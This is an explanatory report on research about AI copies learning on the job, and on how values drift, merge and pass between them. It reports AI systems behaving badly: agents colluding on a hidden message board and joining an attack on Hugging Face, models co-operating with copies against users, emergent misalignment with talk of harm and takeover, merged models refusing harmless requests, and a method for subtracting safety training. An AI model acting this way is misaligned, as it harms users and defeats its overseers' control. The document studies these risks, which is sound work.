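Tadepalli sets σ, a measure of how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even an infinite number of copies raises research output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times. OpenAI's data on its own research suggests a similar bottleneck. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

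In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, each time the total research done so far doubles, efficiency gains must more than double the AI research that the chips can supply, and capability gains must more than double the limit in the formula. From recent data, he estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both with wide margins of error. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. The biggest uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ tenfold.

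Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, so it could be too optimistic. It also has no separate term for experience that copies share. If copies learned on the job and pooled the results, the main effect would probably be to raise the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that this share is already rising fast enough, and that a shortage of AI labour is more likely to hold progress back. In that case, pooled learning would add less to AI research than to the many other jobs that AI can't yet do.

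Trammell also considers a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. He calls the tools for dividing and combining their work "parallelization technology". If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate once but does not keep raising it indefinitely. Copies have an advantage because a new instance starts with the same weights and context as the others and needs no training period. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, followed by a new ceiling.

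Nobody has measured where that ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. A ceiling could still be very high. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that expecting hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers to have a negligible effect requires a strong assumption.

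### What learning from use would do to competition

Patel predicted in August 2026 that if models improve through use, the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and become better still. Customers will also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's, but once a model has spent months learning a firm's habits, replacing it will be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

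In December 2025 he had been much less worried about a runaway leader. He expected rivals to quickly work out and copy any new method of continual learning, and he noted that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. The two predictions are partly compatible, because a rival can copy a method without having the experience that the leader gained by using it. But diminishing returns would shrink the leader's advantage. If the number of lessons grows as the square root of use, a company with ten times as much use learns only about three times as many lessons, and the ones its rival lacks are mostly rare.

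Patel also expects companies to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, those four months would give a competitor with a weaker but public model time to catch up. How much a company loses by waiting again depends on how rare the important lessons are. In four months of internal use at a thousand sessions a day, a model would have about a 70 per cent chance of encountering a lesson that comes up once in 100,000 sessions. A public model with a million sessions a day would almost certainly encounter it on the first day.

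## Do copies keep the same values when they learn apart?

Exact copies of a model start with the same values, but they don't always act alike. Once they learn from different work, their values can change. Even a narrow set of bad experiences is sometimes enough to change how a copy behaves in general.

### Same weights, different conduct

Copies with the same weights have the same probability of taking each action in a given situation, but they can still act differently. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing to a certain harmful request, and a thousand instances receive that request in identical words, about one will agree. Instances also work from different instructions and notes. An instance told to close as many sales as possible may mislead a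 customer, while one told to give neutral advice would not.

A company that hires a thousand people has to vet each of them, while a test of one set of weights applies to every copy. But any flaw in those weights is also in every copy. If each new recruit, human or AI, has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, then about ten of a thousand people will have it, and the other 990 may notice. With a thousand copies of one AI, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them have the flaw, and otherwise none does.

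Copies are also poor at checking each other's work. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, together they miss only 1 per cent. If the second is a copy of the first and tends to miss the same errors, together they may still miss nearly 10 per cent.

### Rare failures in large deployments

A failure that is too rare to show up in testing can still be common in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million sessions. The chance of at least one failure, calculated with the same formula as the chance that some copy meets a rare lesson, is 63 per cent on a day with ten million sessions and 99.9 per cent over a week at that rate. A developer that ran 10,000 test sessions before release would have had a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in ten million, it would have to run about 30 million sessions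 without a failure.

Developers can partly get around this by extrapolating. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful behaviour, even when that probability was very small. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so a small test can indicate how likely the behaviour is to appear across many more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

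The 63 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent. If the failure depends on something many instances encounter at once, such as a particular date or a phrase that suddenly becomes popular, the pattern can be far worse at the same average rate. An average of one failure a day could mean none for ten years and then about 3,650 on a single day.

The failure rate can also rise as the copies learn. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, worked out how this affects a model that runs as many instances. In their mathematical model, an agent repeatedly has to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. It first meets the situation h times among people, who reward only obedience. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only completing the task. The agent learns by counting which choice has earned rewards, so after n rounds in the new environment

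chance of breaking the rule = (1 + n) ÷ (2 + h + n)

With h = 1,000, the chance starts at 0.1 per cent and takes 1,000 rounds to reach 50 per cent. But an evaluator who checks one decision per round will more likely than not have seen a violation after only 37 rounds. If M instances share this learned tendency and the evaluator checks all of them, the median wait for the first violation is approximately

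√(2 × h × ln 2 ÷ M)

A hundred instances therefore shorten the wait for the first violation tenfold, from 37 rounds to about 4. A constant failure rate would shorten it a hundredfold, but here the rate starts near zero and climbs, so the early rounds carry little risk even with many instances. The result holds for an idealized learner that counts rewards, and Brennan and colleagues tested related ideas only on small neural networks, so the square-root relationship may not apply to language models. A single violation can still matter a great deal, because an operator that responds by withdrawing the model also shuts down all the instances that obeyed the rule.

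### Agreement among copies is not agreement with people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel claims that copying removes the principal-agent problem, the risk that someone acting for another person, such as an employee or manager, will pursue different aims. In the firm he describes, copies of the AI chief executive fill the management posts and work only for the company's profits.

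This assumes that the original wants what the owners want. Its copies share its goals, at least at first, so if it secretly cares about something else, they all do, and the company has also lost the employees who might have objected or told the owners. Copying solves the problem inside the management, but Patel says in a footnote that he expects the problem between the AIs and outside shareholders to be "intensified", because the AIs will know everything about the company and the shareholders will know roughly nothing.

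AI agents have already worked together against the wishes of the company running them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and organized themselves into a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Brennan and colleagues note that other agents refused or held back. The agents were not all copies of one model. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that helped investigate, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows that agents can co-operate without being asked, but it does not show that they did so because they had the same weights.

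### Do models co-operate with their copies?

Two copies can have identical values and still have conflicting interests. If each is instructed to earn as many points as it can for itself, both want points, but for different players. Researchers test this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to co-operate or defect. In a typical version, both get 2 points if they co-operate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always defect when they play only once.

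Knowing that the other player is a copy might change this. Suppose there is a probability p that the other player makes the same choice as you, and that otherwise it defects. Then

expected points from co-operating = 2p
expected points from defecting = 1

Co-operating is better if p is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. It is sound under evidential decision theory, since your choice is good evidence of what a copy will do, but under causal decision theory defecting is better even against an exact copy.

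Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on this game. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent and reached full co-operation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never co-operated, even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 co-operated most often at 80 per cent, in seven of ten decisions, and then less as similarity rose further, until it stopped completely. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose roughly at random.

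In their written reasoning, the models that co-operated mostly tried to maximize their own points and rarely mentioned the good of both players, so they did not seem to be acting out of loyalty. When Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two generally treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes co-operated when the score was 100 per cent. Anyone who can feed agents a false similarity score might therefore be able to make them co-operate. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents could collude against users.

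In that part of the study, these models only read a number and were not paired with real copies. Long and Teplica (2025) did use real copies in one experiment in *The AI in the Mirror*. Their game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among the players. With two players, each point contributed leaves the giver 0.2 points worse off and gives the other player 0.8.

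In the two-player version, Long and Teplica falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. This changed average contributions by up to 4 points out of 10. Three of the four models usually gave less when instructed to serve the common good and more when instructed to be selfish. The changes were much smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name.

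They then had four real copies of each model play together, and told some groups that the other players were copies. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more if it was told this, but telling it made no significant difference under selfish instructions. Qwen3 gave as much as 2.5 points more under selfish instructions, while Llama 4 gave less. For GPT-4o, no difference was statistically significant.

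So Sotala's expectation of perfect co-operation doesn't extend to copies with separate goals, which these games deliberately give each player. An operator that wants its copies to work together can give them a common goal. Getting them to check each other is harder, because the operator can't count on copies to stay independent, and small changes in wording can affect whether they do.

### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

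When copies learn separately, their values can diverge as well as their skills. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then talked of harming people and taking over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. It did this in about 20 per cent of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

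Later work found that the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained two copies of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker went after the person with a gun.

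The training was repeated with a second random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. Only two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights, so the effect may matter more for large commercial models than most of these tests suggest.

Three more models became significantly misaligned with only one of the seeds. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, for example, lost 2.1 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 1.0 with the other, and the smaller loss could have been due to chance. This suggests that two copies of one model might end up with different values even if they learn from exactly the same experience, although two seeds are too few to show how often this would happen.

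Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment, when it appeared, came late in training. By then the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its training data more closely. They tried several learning schedules on one model, and none clearly reduced misalignment without fitting the data less well. The two results may be compatible, because a model can keep fitting its examples more closely after its skill at the task has stopped improving. Stopping early is also easier in a 40-step experiment than for a copy that learns at work for months, because new lessons keep arriving and there is no obvious point to stop.

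Examples that aren't deliberately harmful can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. A copy that learns from ordinary work might therefore change in ways nobody intended. However, these experiments trained models on one type of example at a time, and real jobs are more varied.

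### Which behaviour changes?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that researchers can partly predict where the bad behaviour will appear. Before training the model, they recorded its internal signals for the training examples and 822 test prompts, and measured each prompt's distance from the centre of the training examples. After training, they scored the model's answers for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts are less reliable.

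The format of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. So a copy that picks up bad habits in one kind of work is most likely to show them in similar work. The harm is therefore less general than the early reports implied, but a safety test that uses only chat questions could miss a change that shows mainly in code.

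A single misalignment score can hide differences between copies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different mixtures of behaviour. Two copies that drift apart might therefore score the same on a general test even though one has become more deceptive and the other more aggressive.

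### Will copies drift apart or together?

Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he says there are fewer than five prominent ones today, and that they are quite similar because developers trained them on roughly the same data. If they learned from different experience, they could become very different. Today's models may already differ more than he suggests. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how they co-operate.

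Some evidence suggests that copies of one ancestor change in similar ways when they are trained separately. Researchers can compute the direction in which a model's internal signals shift when its answers become misaligned, and compare these directions between copies. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and unrelated directions usually score close to 0. Earlier work found similarities mostly above 0.8 between copies trained on different bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) then compared three separately trained copies of a model with 3 billion weights. It found three attention heads, small components that carry information between words, in the same places in all three copies. The signals from these heads in one copy could partly replace those in another.

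Li and colleagues found that this similarity has limits. A copy trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical copy and one trained on insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or almost none. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction from its signals made it behave better, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction instead made it behave worse.

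So how copies drift probably depends on how similar their work is. A thousand copies that give customers advice might all pick up the same fault, and the operator would again have a flaw in every copy. If some copies give advice and others write code, they might pick up different faults, and a safety test of one would reveal little about the others. Patel's prediction is more plausible in the second case, unless the operator keeps merging the copies. These experiments compared only copies that had become misaligned, though, so it is unclear whether copies that learn from good work also drift in similar directions.

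How well copies remember their original training also matters. In the mathematical model by Brennan and colleagues, an agent that remembers every reward equally well needs about as many bad experiences to reverse its behaviour as it had good ones. An agent that forgets is much easier to change. If each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards whatever earned the latest reward, seven bad experiences in a row are enough, however many good ones came before. Language models are more complicated than either agent, but they also forget, so developers would probably have to keep repeating the original lessons while copies learn on the job.

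### Resetting the copies

The safety researcher Carl Shulman proposed a way to prevent drift before any of these experiments. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, was writing about emulations, detailed computer simulations of particular human brains. Like AI models, these would be files that anyone with the right hardware could copy. His method has three steps:

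1. Save the state of one emulation and test copies of it thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software.
2. If its motives are trustworthy, make as many copies as the work requires.
3. After a short period of work, delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one from the saved state.

With regular resets, no copy works long enough for its values to change much. Shulman thought this would suit jobs where trust is essential. For example, two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to check that both were keeping a treaty. Resets would stop the inspectors from using what they had learned to attack the country they inspected. He also warned that a government could use the same method to staff a loyal army and police force and create a permanent dictatorship. Resetting preserves the values in the saved file, good or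 bad, and any flaw the tests missed comes back with every fresh copy.

The main drawback of resetting copies is that they lose what they learned. A copy that needs three weeks to learn how a company works will never learn it if its operator resets it every night. Shulman suggested saving a new state after a copy has learned what a task requires, but that state may have different values, so the operator would have to test every new state it saves.

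In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that relying on short-lived copies of one mind would greatly reduce innovation. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge specialists into one mind with all their skills. He also doubted that shared values are worth so much trouble. Even copies with exactly the same values can co-ordinate badly, and property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together. This second argument is stronger for emulations of people, who have ordinary human motives, than for AI models, because contracts only help if someone can detect and punish a breach.

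The leading laboratories' frozen models already come close to what Shulman proposed, because an instance that goes wrong in one conversation can't carry the change into the next unless it leaves notes. Continual learning would remove this protection but let copies get better at their jobs. An operator could compromise by resetting the weights and keeping only written notes, but the copies would lose any skill that notes can't convey.

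## How do good and bad dispositions pass between copies?

Some skills can't be conveyed in notes, so an operator that wants to keep them has to merge its copies' weights or train a model on their logs. Both methods can pass on dispositions too. Merging tends to keep what the copies share, good or bad, and to weaken what only one of them has. Training on logs can pass on a disposition even if nothing in the logs refers to it.

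### A toy model of drift

Suppose that one number measures how far a copy has moved towards a bad behaviour, such as flattering customers. Each copy moves by

drift = 0.1 + a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

The 0.1 is the same for all copies and might come from a reward that slightly favours flattery everywhere. The random amount depends on which customers the copy served, and in a single copy it usually outweighs the shared part. A copy has a 54 per cent chance of moving towards flattery and a 46 per cent chance of moving away from it.

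Averaging 10,000 copies divides the standard deviation of the random part of the drift by 100, because independent deviations partly cancel. The shared part stays at 0.1, so the merged model has a drift of 0.1, give or take 0.01.

Merging removes nearly all of the copies' individual quirks. Even a copy that went badly wrong, with a drift of 50, would raise the average by only 0.005. But the merged model is almost certain to flatter people slightly more than the ancestor did. If the operator merges every night and nothing corrects the shared drift, the shared part builds up much faster than the random part. After 100 nights the shared part is 10, while the random part has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

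In real networks, behaviour isn't linear in the weights, so applying half of an update may produce almost none of the behaviour or almost all of it. Updates also differ in size, and a copy that has changed five times as much as the others shifts the average five times as far as each of them does.

### Merging a misaligned copy

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) compares a bad disposition that both copies share with one that only one copy has. The experiments used LoRA add-ons for two models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Some add-ons made the models give bad medical advice, and others made them give risky financial advice. With either kind, the models also showed emergent misalignment on unrelated subjects.

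Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned add-on with either another misaligned one or a benign one, and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, where 100 per cent is a weighted average of the two parents' misalignment rates if both were misaligned, or the misaligned add-on's own rate if its partner was benign.

| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
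|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

The shared disposition survived almost intact, as in the toy model. This fits the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that medical and financial training shift a model's internal signals in similar directions. Training on insecure code shifted them in a different direction. Merging a copy trained on insecure code with one given the medical training might therefore weaken the misalignment of both, but Zhou and Rodolà didn't test such a pair.

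The toy model predicts that an equal mix with a benign partner should leave half of the unshared disposition, but only about 1 per cent remained. This result is encouraging for an operator with one bad copy among many good ones.

However, the broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm did. When the benign partner made up 40 per cent of the merge, the medical add-on for Qwen retained 10 per cent of its broad misalignment but 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four misaligned add-ons and seven mixing levels, the narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. A merged model could therefore pass a safety test of general questions and still give dangerous medical advice.

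The narrow behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly. Zhou and Rodolà deleted random parts of an add-on's update without merging the add-on with anything. The narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons.

### An ability that merging could not produce

Zhou and Rodolà also tested a useful ability with activation oracles, add-ons that let a language model read another model's internal signals and answer questions about them. One oracle had learned to classify signals, a second to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, and a third had trained on both tasks together. The test was to extract a secret word that another model had learned to hide, a task none of the oracles had practised.

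The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7 per cent of cases, while the other two each found it in at most 9.5 per cent. Merging those two produced oracles that found it in 6.2 to 12.6 per cent of cases, depending on the method. The best merge still retained 84 per cent of the joint oracle's performance on the classification used in training.

This is because a weighted merge can only combine directions in which at least one parent has moved. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the best combination of the two separate updates captured 37 per cent of the joint update, measured by squared size. The missing part was useless alone, but adding it back gradually restored the ability.

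This suggests that some dispositions form only when one model learns from several kinds of experience together. Pooling the copies' logs could then produce dispositions that merging their weights could not. The same limit might stop some bad dispositions from forming in a merge, but a result about one ability is weak evidence for that. All these experiments merged only two small add-ons at a time, on models with at most 14 billion weights.

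### When one update is much larger

A 2024 study by Hasan Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Zhou and Rodolà found what looks like the opposite with a benign partner, but they scaled the benign update to the same size as the misaligned one. In practice, the two updates won't necessarily be the same size.

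Choudhary and colleagues studied what happens when the sizes differ. They fully fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3. One learned to grade how harmful a medical request is, on a scale from 0 to 3. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the copies in equal shares.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests accepted |
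|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept almost all of the tendency to refuse, even though the other copy hardly ever refused, but they lost nearly all of the ability to recognize degrees of harm. They also rejected between 19 and 27 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 7 per cent for the original. So a good disposition did pass into the merge, but with little of the judgement needed to apply it.

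The two updates were almost perpendicular rather than opposed, with a similarity of 0.011, but the refusal update was four to five times larger in every layer. When the two updates had opposite signs for the same weight, TIES kept the sign of the larger change, which came from the refusal update 73.5 per cent of the time.

Plain averaging has no such rule and halves both updates, whatever their size. A possible explanation is that half of a very large update is still enough to make a model refuse, while half of a small one is too little for a task that needs precise answers. That task also requires the model to give a valid grade. The original model scored 0.3 per cent, when guessing among four grades would score about 25 per cent, so it can't have been giving grades in the right form.

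The refusing copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading copy on about 9,000. To test whether this imbalance caused the collapse, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusing copy on only 9,000 examples. With three of the four merging methods, grading accuracy was still 10.5 per cent or less. The fourth, DARE with TIES, raised it to 20 per cent, but refusals fell to 29.2 per cent. Unequal data is therefore not the whole explanation. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of how well the copy refuses, because the new copy was worse at refusing before the merge.

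### Merging to improve a model's values

Developers can also use merging to combine good dispositions. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless. One is to train a single copy on a mixture of examples of all three qualities. The other is to train separate copies, each on one or two of the qualities, and then merge the copies.

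Honesty and harmlessness partly conflict. When Yang and colleagues trained Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, only to be harmless, its honesty score fell from 62.2 to 59.0. Training it only to be honest lowered its harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4.

Merging came out ahead on both models they tested. The table gives the average percentage gain over the starting model across the three qualities.

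| | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Plain averaging | 7.39% | 0.04% |
| Best merging method | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues' own method, based on TSV-Merge, did best. It keeps a different number of directions in each layer and is meant to filter out noise from the training examples. Plain averaging did worse than the best data mixture, so the advantage of merging depends on the method.

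The gains behind these averages were also uneven. On Llama 3, the best merge improved helpfulness by 1.4 per cent, honesty by 8.8 per cent and harmlessness by 34.7 per cent. The harmlessness gain came entirely from OR-Bench, a test of refusals, while the score on the other harmlessness test fell from 91.2 to 89.9. On Mistral, the best merge was slightly less honest than the starting model. Merging helped balance the three qualities but did not fully preserve the quality each copy was best at.

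A developer can also merge a model with the earlier version it was trained from, which shrinks all the changes made by the later training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) uses this method to reduce overconfidence. Pretrained models are usually well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 70 per cent of the time when they are 70 per cent confident. Training them to follow instructions worsens their calibration. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a knowledge test from 0.02 to 0.53.

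Mixing the trained model with its ancestor restored much of the calibration and sometimes made the result more accurate than either one. On a test of difficult science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 per cent of the instruction update got 33.0 per cent right, compared with 31.5 per cent for the ancestor and 29.1 per cent for the fully trained model. The mixed model's calibration gap was 0.065, against 0.320 for the fully trained model.

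Moving the mixture towards the ancestor also increased toxic output, because the same update contains both the overconfidence and some of the safety training. An operator who scales down an update to weaken one disposition also weakens others. Song and Zheng describe a deliberate version of this problem, in which anyone who can isolate the update that made a model safe can subtract it and recover an unsafe model.

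### Why do these results differ?

Whether a disposition survives merging depends partly on the directions of the updates. If two updates of size 1 both point straight towards a bad behaviour, their average also has size 1 and points the same way. If the second update is instead perpendicular to the first, the average moves only 0.5 towards the behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà's pairs of misaligned add-ons were close to the first case, and their benign pairs were closer to the second.

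The size of the updates also matters. If the perpendicular update has size 5, the average still moves 0.5 towards the bad behaviour, but it moves 2.5 in the perpendicular direction, and this larger change can disrupt or override the smaller one. When Zhou and Rodolà stopped matching the sizes, one strongly aligned add-on removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm, even though it made up only 10 per cent of the merge. Choudhary and colleagues' refusal update overrode a good ability in much the same way. A misaligned copy with an unusually large update could probably override good dispositions too, which may be how one bad model can misalign a whole merge.

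The merging method also changes the outcome. When a benign partner made up 10 per cent of the merge, a plain mix retained 85 per cent of Qwen's broad misalignment, while TIES retained only 48 per cent. But TIES, like other methods that reduce interference, doesn't separate harmful changes from useful ones, so it also retained less of what the add-on was meant to learn, 66 per cent instead of 85.

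When a company merges many copies of one model, the copies' weight updates will often be similar in size, because the copies learn for the same length of time under the same recipe. If the copies also do similar work, any fault they pick up is likely to shift their weights in a similar direction. Merging preserves a bad disposition best under these conditions.

### Passing on a trait through unrelated data

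If a company pools logs instead of weights, deleting every bad example before training on the logs may not be enough to keep bad traits from spreading. A model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their best-known experiment, which has five steps:

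1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
4. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student now often names cats. A misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment in the same way. Nature Asia reports that students trained on number lists from such a teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

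*Nature* published the latest version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, on 15 April 2026. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. They acknowledged that most of the traits they studied were simple and that the mechanism was still unclear.

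### Why a common ancestor matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. A model with two weights, v and w, illustrates the idea. Both weights are 0 in the common ancestor. The model has a trait with strength 3v + w and an unrelated output, v − w.

One training step strengthens the teacher's trait by changing each weight in proportion to its influence on the trait. With a step size of 0.1, v becomes 0.3 and w becomes 0.1, so the trait now has strength 1. The unrelated output also changes, from 0 to 0.2, because it depends on the same weights.

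The student starts from the same ancestor and learns only to reproduce the unrelated output. One step of size 0.5 takes v to 0.1 and w to −0.1, which matches the teacher's 0.2 exactly. But the student's trait has also risen, from 0 to 0.2, although nobody trained it on the trait. In general,

student's gain in the trait = teacher's step size × student's step size × overlap²

The overlap measures how much the same weights influence both outputs. Here it is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, so the gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2² = 0.2. Because the overlap is squared, the gain can't be negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and moves it towards the trait unless the overlap is zero.

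The guarantee does not hold if the student has a different ancestor. For example, if its trait depended on the weights as v + 3w, the same step would reduce the trait by 0.2.

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps. The teacher and student were small networks with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's extra outputs.

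After this training, the student read digits with an average accuracy of 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The steps that matched the teacher's meaningless outputs were nearly perpendicular to the steps that would have improved digit reading, with an average similarity of 0.0075, but their small bias toward better digit reading added up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy dropped to 10 per cent, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

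These networks shared only their random starting weights, which is usually not enough for averaging to work. A trait might therefore pass between two models through data even when averaging their weights would produce a model that doesn't work. But *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies near the common starting point, and that a teacher that has moved far from it may pass on a smaller share of what it learned.

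### When subliminal learning fails

In language models the effect is much less reliable than the theorem might suggest. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's internal signals in one direction. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's signals this way, and training the student on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's signals in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for cats.

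This explains why the effect is weaker between different models, which represent the same idea by different directions. It also explains why some traits don't pass to the student. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried on one model, including rabbits and giraffes, adding the steering vector directly did not create the preference, and the student did not learn it from numbers either.

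Small changes in the set-up can also remove the effect. Nief and colleagues taught a student model to prefer wolves under its standard opening instructions. It mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with those instructions and 12.9 per cent without them, which is close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. They found the effect was strongest with medium-sized LoRA add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights.

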